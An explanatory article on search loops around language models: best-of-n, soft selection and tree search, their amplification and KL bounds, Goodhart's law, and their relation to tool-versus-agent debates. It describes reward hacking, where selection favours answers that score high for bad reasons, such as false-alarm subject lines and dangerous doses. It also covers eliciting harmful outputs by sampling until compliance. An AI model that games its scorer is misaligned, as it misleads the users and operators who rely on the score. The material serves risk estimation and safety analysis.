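# Search over model outputs as a source of agency

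## What a search loop adds to a model that only generates

In search over model outputs, a program outside a generative AI model requests many candidate answers, such as prose, computer code or mathematical proofs, scores each one, keeps the best and often repeats the process. Engineers use this method to get better results without retraining the model. It also matters to AI safety researchers because it can make a model part of a system that works steadily toward a target. Without such a loop, a model that returns text only on request has no obvious way to pursue a goal from one request to the next.

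The model that produces the candidates is the *generator*. A language model generates text in small pieces, or tokens. Given a request x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and continues until it draws a token that ends the text. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

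p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each request draws one answer from this distribution, and then the computation stops. The generator's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, do not change. The answer affects later output only if someone copies it into the next request. A current model may try and reject several ideas in the private reasoning before its answer, so a single draw can include some searching. But no outside procedure compares the finished answer with alternatives, and the generator receives no information about what happened when someone used it. A second draw usually gives a different answer, and search depends on that variation.

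The hope that systems that only answer would be safer than systems that act predates today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"; *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. He argued that tools and agents both first calculate the action that would maximize some parameter. A tool then displays the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Since programmers can usually keep the two steps apart, Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs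 Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement would not last. People who check every answer slow a system down. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm, for example, no improvement elsewhere can more than double its speed. Users also check less as their trust grows. And a system that can choose its own actions, such as which data to collect or how long to compute, becomes better at answering too. Gwern's argument is mostly about what people will choose to build, and it doesn't refute Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents.

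Karnofsky's tool computes a maximum over candidate actions, whereas a language model sampled once does not maximize any objective that anyone has written down. A search loop adds this maximization step.

### Scores and what they stand for

The step needs a *scorer*, which assigns a number, or a pass or fail, to each candidate. A scorer can be a short program, a learned reward model (a neural network that predicts how people would rate an output), a second language model instructed to grade, or a person. The *search loop* gets candidates from the generator, has the scorer rate them, and selects what to keep or try next. The simplest version, best-of-n, draws n independent outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, which takes only a few lines of code.

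People seldom want a high score for its own sake. A hospital that scores draft discharge letters for readability wants patients to take the right pills at home. Readability is the *proxy score*, which the search raises, and the patients' recovery is the *true objective*. The two may correlate closely across the letters that doctors ordinarily write but not across letters that a search has picked for their readability, for instance because the most readable letter omits the awkward warning about drug interactions. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure.

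*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that fails the purpose of the score. The omitted warning would be an example. No part of the system has to intend this, because a loop that keeps high scorers also keeps those that score high for bad reasons. Some generators may make the problem worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match what the user meant. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, a loop that pairs such a generator with an AI grader is more prone to reward hacking, because the candidates are already tailored to the grader before the loop selects the highest scorers.

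A *verifier* is a scorer that leaves much less room for this, because it checks correctness by a definite procedure, such as running a program's tests or checking a formal proof line by line. A flattering tone won't get a proof with a gap past a proof checker. But what a verifier checks can still differ from what people wanted. A proof checker can certify a proof of the wrong theorem if someone wrote the statement carelessly, and a program can pass every test while failing on an input the tests leave out.

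### Five questions for any system

Products that contain a search loop come under many names, and the marketing rarely identifies the parts. Five questions are enough to find them.

1. What proposes? Usually a language model, but a random change to an existing program or a person's first draft can also supply candidates.
2. What scores? The answer should name the actual quantity. "Quality" is a hope, and "the mean rating from a second language model on a ten-point scale" is a scorer.
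3. What selects? A rule may take the single highest score, keep the top few, or accept anything above a threshold. Sometimes a person chooses.
4. What does the system remember between rounds? It may keep nothing, or it may store the best candidate so far, a list of failures, or a full history.
5. What touches the world? Somewhere an output stops being a candidate and has an effect: the system sends an email, a robot moves, or a reader acts on advice.

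Suppose a shop uses a tool to choose the subject line of its newsletter. An employee types in this week's offers, and a language model proposes 50 subject lines. A click predictor, which the shop fitted to its past mailings, scores each line by its predicted click rate, and ordinary code selects the line with the highest score. The mail server then acts on the world by sending the newsletter under that line to every customer on the list. The tool keeps no memory from one newsletter to the next.

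Suppose most of the 50 lines have a predicted click rate between 2% and 4%, but "There is a problem with your order" has a predicted rate of 9%. The prediction may be accurate, since worried customers do click. But the shop wanted to sell to customers who would keep trusting it, and the tool sent them all a false alarm. Each part worked as designed. The generator wrote this line as one of 50 plausible ones, the predictor estimated clicks, and the code picked the line with the highest estimate.

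The loop also makes the shop send false alarms more often. Suppose the generator writes a false alarm once in 200 subject lines. Without the loop, the shop would send one in 0.5% of its newsletters. With 50 independent draws per newsletter, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. If the predictor ranks false alarms above everything else, the tool sends one every time that happens. The generator is the same in both cases, and someone who tested it by reading a few dozen of its subject lines would probably have seen nothing wrong.

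The map is most useful when a designer proposes a change, because many changes alter just one answer. If an employee picks from the top five lines instead of letting the code take the maximum, the selection step changes, and an attentive employee would catch the false alarm. Whether the employee is still attentive in the fortieth week is a small-scale version of Gwern's question about human checking. If the tool shows the generator last round's winner and asks for something better, the memory changes, and the search can move toward lines the generator would hardly ever write from the original request. If the shop replaces the predictor with real clicks, by first mailing ten candidates to small groups of customers, the scorer becomes more accurate, but the search now affects customers while it is still running, and some of them receive the bad lines. If the shop instead predicts how many people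 will unsubscribe and selects the lowest figure, the same generator and code serve a different goal.

Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, can be described with the same questions. The software proposes routes, scores them by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. Only the answer to the fifth question separates it from an agent in his sense, because a driver decides whether to follow the route. Gwern's objection applies to that answer, since many drivers do follow the directions, and together they change the traffic that the software is routing them through. "A person" is therefore an incomplete answer to the fifth question, because how often that person departs from the recommendation matters at least as much as who decides.

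### An optimizer with its search on the outside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines *optimizer* more precisely than everyday usage does. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". Planning algorithms qualify because they search through possible plans, and the learning algorithms that train neural networks qualify because they search through possible parameters.

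The paper is mainly concerned that training might produce a neural network that itself searches over plans, which it terms a mesa-optimizer. The network's objective could differ from the training algorithm's, and safety properties of the training algorithm might not carry over to it. In the newsletter tool, the search is visible in the code around the network. Whether the tool meets the definition of an optimizer depends on what counts as "the system". If the system is only the generator, the 50 draws and the click predictor fall outside it and are not evidence that the generator is an optimizer. If the system also includes the predictor and the selection code, it meets both conditions, with the possible subject lines as the search space and the predicted click rate as the objective.

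Researchers would have to infer a mesa-optimizer's objective from its weights and behaviour, whereas the objective of an outside search loop is a separate component that an engineer can find, test on its own and replace. This advantage shrinks when the scorer is a large neural network, because the engineer can then locate the objective but not read it. With a human scorer, it is debatable whether anything in the system represents the objective explicitly. The generator may also search internally for something other than what the loop selects for, and inspecting the loop would not reveal that inner objective.

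The definition sets no minimum strength, so a loop that generates two subject lines and keeps the better one is an optimizer, and so is Google Maps. Being an optimizer in this sense is therefore far from enough to make something an agent, which must pass further tests. The definition also leaves open how much of the danger people fear from AI comes from optimization itself.

### One model, two setups

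ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, shows how much a fixed model's score can depend on the setup around it. In its turn-based puzzle games, a model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Models score higher the fewer actions they need compared with human players. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 100% in the entry dated 17 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra reached that figure with an adapter suited to OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms. Google's Gemini 4 Argon dropped further, from 97.5% with its provider's adapter to 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%, so the choice of setup also changes which company comes first.

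Engineers call this software a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes it as the software that sets which tools a model can use, what carries over between requests and how its context is managed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions, the standard harness and the adapter. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, and it scored higher with the adapter at every level. At the highest effort level, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% while the cost fell from about $26,100 to $17,300. By comparison, the newer model gained under eight points over GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness.

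OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its models deserved better scores, but its explanation is specific enough to check, and ARC Prize's own later runs with GPT-6 Astra are consistent with it.

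In these runs, the model proposes a move and the harness passes it to the game. This is not search in the sense of best-of-n, because neither harness, as ARC Prize describes them, draws several candidate moves and keeps the best. OpenAI also notes that models cannot see their scores during play. Of the five questions, only the fourth, about memory, has a different answer for the two setups. A setup is thus more than its search procedure, and crediting a better result to search requires holding memory, tools and context handling constant. The distinction already appeared in ARC Prize's account of its 2025 competition, which reported commercial models separately from "refinement solutions" that outside developers had built on top of them.

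ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness named PRO-LONG, which gave the model a sandbox for running code. The model wrote its own tools for each game, including search algorithms and planners. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and wrote a script that compared its predictions with what the game displayed. The search ran outside the network, as it does in the newsletter tool, but the model, not the engineers who built the harness, had written the search procedure. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. In such a system, the answers to the five questions can change during a run, so inspecting the harness beforehand will not reveal any search the model later builds.

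## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

A search that a model writes for itself during a game is hard to analyse in advance. Best-of-n, the method behind the newsletter tool, is much easier, because an engineer fixes the whole procedure beforehand: n independent draws, one score for each, and a random choice if several tie for the highest. The answers that it returns follow a different probability distribution from the generator's own, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out exactly. Suppose no two possible answers have the same score. For an answer y, let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The gap between them is p(y), the generator's own probability of writing y. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score no higher than y but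 do not all score lower, so

pₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Suppose a generator writes a particular answer 1% of the time, and we sample 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score. If that answer scores higher than every other possible answer, the chance of keeping it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it is in the middle of the ranking, the chance is about 10⁻³⁰.

### The most a single selection can do

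The *amplification factor* of an answer y is pₙ(y)/p(y), how many times more likely the search is to return y than a single draw is. Under best-of-n it never exceeds n, because the search can only return an answer that it drew, and the chance of drawing y at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. The argument doesn't depend on the scorer, so the bound holds for a learned reward model, a careless person or a scorer that an enemy has tampered with. It also holds for any group of answers taken together, such as all the subject lines that raise a false alarm. The newsletter generator wrote those 0.5% of the time, so with 50 draws the bound was 25%, and the exact worst case was the 22% worked out earlier.

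The bound also limits the benefits of sampling. If the generator finds a correct proof once in a million attempts on average, a loop with 1,000 draws has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning one, even with a perfect proof checker.

Two common variations loosen this limit. Some loops have no fixed n and keep drawing until an answer passes a threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a share w of the generator's answers pass, each passing answer becomes 1/w times more likely. A threshold that one answer in 10,000 passes therefore amplifies by 10,000, even though no setting specifies that number. Other systems select at several steps on the way to a final result. Five steps with 10 draws each have a combined limit of 10⁵, although the system makes only 50 draws.

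The amplification factor describes one answer. To describe the whole distribution, researchers use the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the amplification factor over the answers that the search returns. It is zero if the search changes nothing, and natural logarithms give it in units called nats. For best-of-n it has a short derivation. Replace each answer's score by its rank u among everything the generator might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A plain draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. All n draws land below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since a plain draw has density 1, n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the amplification factor at rank u. With n = 10 it is 10 at the very top and about 0.02 in the middle. Over the winners, log u averages −1/n, which gives

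KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound, because a generator can write the same answer twice. Their simplest example is a generator that outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance and a scorer that prefers 1. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the actual divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the search always returns 1. The formula is close to exact when repeats are unlikely, as with long essays or programs, and too high for a request such as "What is the capital of France?"

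| n | Limit on amplification | Bits of selection | KL divergence (nats) | Expected best of n standard normal draws | Chance of outscoring a fresh plain draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 6.6 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 99.9% |

Bits of selection are log₂ n, the number of halvings needed to reduce n candidates to one. The fifth column gives standard deviations above the generator's average, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The last column is n/(n + 1), since each of n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best and the search includes n of them.

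Returns diminish quickly because the hundredth draw has only a 1 in 100 chance of beating the 99 before it, and the thousandth only a 1 in 1,000 chance. If scores are normally distributed, going from 10 to 100 draws raises the expected best score by 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73. In that case, the best of n draws grows roughly like the square root of 2 log n (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*). The best score levels off sooner if scores have an upper limit and grows faster if their distribution has a heavier tail.

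The limit on amplification keeps rising with the number of draws. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws improves the expected score by less than a third, but the maximum factor by which the loop can multiply a rare output's probability grows tenfold. An engineer who watches only the score will think the extra draws have almost no effect.

### A harmful answer with a chance of one in a million

Suppose a service answers questions about medicines, and for one common question the generator recommends a dangerous dose once in a million draws. The scorer rewards confident, specific answers and ranks this one above all the others. If the service samples n = 1,000 answers and keeps the best, it gives the dangerous answer with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or almost exactly 1 in 1,000. If 10,000 people ask the question each day, the service would give the dangerous answer about ten times a day, compared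 with about once every 100 days if it sampled a single answer.

If the scorer had ranked the dangerous answer below most others, the search would almost never have returned it. But someone who doesn't know how the scorer would rank an answer that nobody has seen yet can rely only on the bound.

A tester who reads 1,000 plain answers to the question has a 99.9% chance of missing the problem, and would need to read about three million for a 95% chance of seeing the bad answer. Running the complete loop 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of seeing it. That takes a million draws from the generator, but the tester reads only 1,000 answers.

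*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the training. The study first took one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, then drew 10,000 answers per request and had a judge model grade them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first test and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% in the second. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Two of the models also changed places in the safety ranking once the number of samples passed 1,000. These are small models, and the judge presumably makes some errors, which matter more over 10,000 answers than over one. A person who keeps pressing the retry button until the model complies is running a search of this kind, and so is any loop whose scorer favours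 compliance.

Drawing 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries where this probability is highest. The researchers therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest values in a small test set, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend the line to the number of queries the deployed model will receive. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries have the highest values, and the method assumes that real users send the same mix of queries as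 the test set.

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a bad event for a single request. The tester draws from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then corrects the average by multiplying each result by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. Angell and colleagues alter the model itself by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling requires. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model and periodically shifts the sampling budget towards half-written answers that look likely to reach the rare event.

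*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to ARC Prize), studies even rarer events. Very small models read random inputs, and the task is to estimate how often a model outputs a chosen token, when the true frequency is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Plain sampling almost always gave an estimate of zero, which doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-million event from one that never happens. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find at least one example of the event. ARC's alternative fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates into its tail. It is less accurate, but it can give an estimate without finding an example.

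The np bound extends these estimates to a search loop. If the generator gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 per draw, best-of-100 gives one at most 1% of the time, whatever scorer it uses. The estimate applies only to the wording tested, though. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

### Having a good answer and finding it

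Sampling many answers and keeping the best works only if a good answer is among the samples (*coverage*) and the scorer picks it out (*selection*). *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrated the distinction by drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem from models of that period.

Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose on almost every task. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. This comparison somewhat favors repeated sampling, because the 56% counts a problem as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests, so it applies to developers who already have those tests. Repeated sampling also saved money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek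 model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

Selection was much harder on MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems for which Brown and colleagues had no automatic checker. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They tried picking the final answer by majority vote, with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model, but the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Lucky guesses don't explain the gap between coverage and accuracy. When the team read 105 worked solutions that reached correct answers on an easier set of problems, more than 90% of them reasoned validly, so a better scorer would have had valid reasoning to detect.

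If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially with k. But Brown and colleagues found that coverage across a whole benchmark improves much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to variation in difficulty across problems. If every problem had a 50% success rate, ten attempts would leave 0.1% unsolved. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, still averaging 50%, ten attempts would leave about 9% unsolved, because the model rarely solves the hardest problems. The average failure rate then follows a power law even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

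Sampling more answers helps a lot in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. Ten tries would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding Gemma-7B as a second model helps less than one might hope, because it tends to fail on the same problems. In tests by Brown and colleagues, no model in the older Pythia family solved any of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

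Selection stops improving before coverage does. A majority vote converges on the model's most common answer, so on any problem where that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to return a wrong answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, find that the vote settles within a few dozen draws. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) shows the same pattern with a trained verifier. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage on 441 hard problems from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%.

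Iyengar gives an exact formula for a scorer that accepts or rejects. Let the generator be right with probability p. The scorer accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. A single draw is then right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). After n draws,

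P(success) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which does not depend on n. The second is the chance that the scorer accepts anything, which approaches 1 as n grows. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the generator solves a problem 10% of the time. Ten draws succeed 51% of the time. Fifty draws contain a right answer 99.5% of the time, but the success rate levels off at 67%. On a harder problem, which the generator solves 1% of the time, the success rate with the same scorer levels off at 15%, because wrong answers are so common that most of the accepted ones are wrong. A scorer that seems accurate on easy problems can therefore be much less reliable on hard ones, where people most want to use search.

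Small scorer error rates greatly reduce the benefit of sampling many answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a small model that solved 20.9% of a set of school mathematics problems in one attempt. When a perfect scorer chose among 32 answers, accuracy was 77.2%. Randomly flipping 10% of the scorer's verdicts reduced accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 28.7%. With a scorer that checked only the answer's format, accuracy was 21.3%, about the same as with no selection.

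Random scoring errors tend to average out if the system scores an answer repeatedly, but real scorers often repeat the same errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote of more judges helps only if it raises the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. On those problems, it raised the rate for wrong answers by the larger factor.

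When a scorer returns a number, the highest-scoring right answer has to beat the highest-scoring wrong one. In the analysis by Yano and colleagues, the result depends on the two groups' average scores at small n and on their upper tails at large n. A scorer that usually prefers right answers can still fail under heavy sampling if it occasionally gives a wrong answer an extremely high score.

### How many to draw, and a softer way to choose

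When the scorer is a reliable verifier, the choice of n, the number of answers drawn, depends mostly on how much compute is available. To have a 95% chance of at least one right answer on a problem with success rate p, a system needs about 3/p draws, so 30 for a rate of 10% and 300 for a rate of 1%. With an imperfect scorer, drawing more answers stops helping once the system almost always accepts one. With a learned reward model, the true quality of the chosen answer may decline beyond some n, as it did in experiments in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026).

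Neither point can be determined from the model's name or size. Iyengar's method runs a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task on tasks with known answers, to estimate how difficulty and scorer errors vary. It then uses the success formula to compare ways of allocating the budget. On tasks outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

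Changing n is a crude way to control the strength of the search, since it sets the cost and the pressure towards high scores together. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) separates them. The system still draws and scores n answers, but then picks one at random, giving answer i the probability

exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ)

where rᵢ is its score and λ is a positive number called the temperature. Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. At λ = 0.1 the system picks them with probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.1%, and at λ = 1 with 43%, 35% and 21%. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice becomes uniform, which is the same as one plain draw. Readers who compare papers should check the convention, because Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define λ the other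 way up, so that a large value means strong selection.

Soft best-of-n approximates the distribution with the highest average score among all those within a given KL divergence of the generator. That distribution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the total to 1. Nobody can sample from it directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer. The divergence between soft best-of-n and this distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Khalaf and colleagues get almost as close with plain best-of-n by setting n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution.

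The temperature sets a second limit on rare outputs. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible weight is exp(1/λ) times the lowest, so no answer becomes more than exp(1/λ) times as likely, however many draws the system makes. At λ = 0.5 that factor is 7.4. With 1,000 draws, the dangerous dose that had a one-in-a-million chance would then reach users about 7 times in a million, whereas ordinary best-of-n returned it 1,000 times in a million. The average score falls, however, because the system often passes over its highest-scoring candidate, even when that candidate is the best answer.

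Developers can also fine-tune a model on the winning answers from best-of-n sampling, as Meta did with Llama 2. The resulting model writes such answers in a single draw, so an inspector would find no search loop around it.

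## Searching through partial answers as a tree

Best-of-n scores an answer only after the generator has finished it. If a proof goes wrong in its second line, the system still generates the remaining thirty, then discards the good first line with the rest. Tree search scores answers while they are incomplete. A program samples several possible next steps from the generator, estimates how promising each resulting partial answer is, continues from the better ones, and goes back to an earlier point when a branch fails. The request is the root of the tree, each step is a branch, and each finished answer is a leaf.

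*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) applied this idea to language models. One of its tests was the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each step combines two numbers into one. The generator might propose 9 + 13 = 22, which leaves 4, 10 and 22, and also 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. A language model then rates each position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Suppose it rates both "maybe", and the program tries the first because 22 is close to 24. No combination of 4, 10 and 22 makes 24, so the program goes back to 4, 4 and 10 and finds that (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the method clearly beat step-by-step prompting and majority voting on this game, a creative writing task and small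 crosswords, but it used a lot of compute.

The rating is an estimate of the partial answer's *value*, which researchers define in more than one way. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the average score of the finished answers that the generator would write from that point. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines it as 1 if any continuation reaches a correct solution and 0 otherwise. If a correct proof scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, an opening that leads to a correct proof once in a thousand attempts has a value of 0.001 under the first definition and 1 under the second. A program can estimate value by asking a language model to rate the partial answer, by using a model trained on partial answers with known outcomes, or by finishing the partial answer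 and scoring the result, which is called a *rollout*.

### Greedy selection, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

*Greedy* step-by-step selection draws several candidates for the next step, keeps the one with the highest score and never revisits that choice. *Beam search* keeps the b best partial answers, draws continuations of each, pools them and keeps the best b. This makes a single bad estimate less damaging, but beam search also discards rejected paths permanently. *Best-first search* can go back to earlier paths because it stores every partial answer that it has not yet continued and always extends the one with the highest score, however old.

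*Monte Carlo tree search* uses the results of earlier visits to decide where to look next. *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026) divides each round into four phases:

1. Selection: the program moves down from the root through branches it has already built.
2. Expansion: at the edge of the tree, it draws new steps from the generator.
3. Simulation: it finishes one of the new partial answers with a rollout and scores the result.
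4. Backpropagation: it adds that score to the record of every branch along the path.

In the first phase, the usual rule, which *SYMPHONY* (2026) sets out, is to pick the branch s with the highest value of

Q(s) + c · √(ln N(parent) / N(s))

where Q(s) is the average score of the rollouts through s, N is the number of visits, and c sets how strongly the program favours branches it has seldom tried. Suppose a position has had 20 visits, 15 of them through branch A with an average score of 0.6 and five through branch B with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, A gets 1.05 and B gets 1.27, so the program tries B again. With c = 0.2 they get 0.69 and 0.65, and the program stays with A.

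### How far forty draws can go

Suppose an answer has five steps, and the program draws eight candidates for each step and keeps the best. By the np bound from the last section, no candidate becomes more than eight times as likely as in a plain draw. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its step probabilities, so the answer can become at most 8⁵, or 32,768, times as likely.

The KL divergence adds up across steps. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total is at most the average number of steps times the formula for a single selection. For best-of-8, that formula gives log 8 − 7/8, or 1.20 nats, so the bound for five steps is 6.0 nats.

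| | Best of 8 at each of five steps | Best of 40 whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates scored | 40 | 40 |
| Text generated, in whole answers | 8 | 40 |
| Limit on amplification | 32,768 | 40 |
| Limit on KL divergence | 6.0 nats | 2.7 nats |

Best-of-n on whole answers would need about 1,120 samples before its KL divergence from the generator could reach 6.0 nats. That is 140 times as much text as the step-by-step search generates. Scoring each step can therefore move outputs much further from the generator's distribution for the same compute.

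The search comes near the higher limit only if every step is unusual and the scorer ranks it first each time. Suppose an answer has five steps, and the generator writes each one 1% of the time. A single draw has a one in 10 billion chance of producing the answer. Best-of-40 on whole answers can raise that to one in 250 million, and best-of-8 at each step can raise it to about one in 360,000. But if the first four steps are ordinary and the last is equally rare whatever comes before it, step-by-step selection multiplies its chance by at most eight, which is less than best-of-40 allows. How much step-by-step selection raises the risk of a harmful output therefore depends on whether that output needs one rare step, like a wrong dose in the last sentence of a medical answer, or several, as a long plan for breaking into a computer network may.

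The same reasoning applies to any tree in which the program draws at most k independent candidates at each point. With d steps, the limit is kᵈ. *Plan-MCTS* (2026), which searches over plans for navigating websites, uses a maximum depth of five and a width of three. If its three candidates are independent draws, the limit is 243, although its search budget is only 10.

People use tree search because sampling whole answers works poorly when many steps must all be right. Suppose an answer has five steps and the generator gets each one right 10% of the time. A whole answer is then right once in 100,000 draws on average. A program that draws 30 candidates for each step and chooses among them with a perfect scorer finds a right answer 81% of the time. If it used the same amount of text to generate 30 whole answers, its chance would be 0.03%. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also finds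 that the number of whole answers needed grows exponentially with length, in a simplified model where an answer's score is the average of the scores of independent pieces.

Mudgal and colleagues tested this with a small language model that stayed fixed and a separate scorer trained to estimate the value of partial answers. Choosing the best of K candidate blocks of text at each step matched the reward of choosing the best of K whole answers, with K up to ten times smaller. The scorer also worked with a different language model without further training. They compared only models with divergences below 10 nats, because models beyond that show clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

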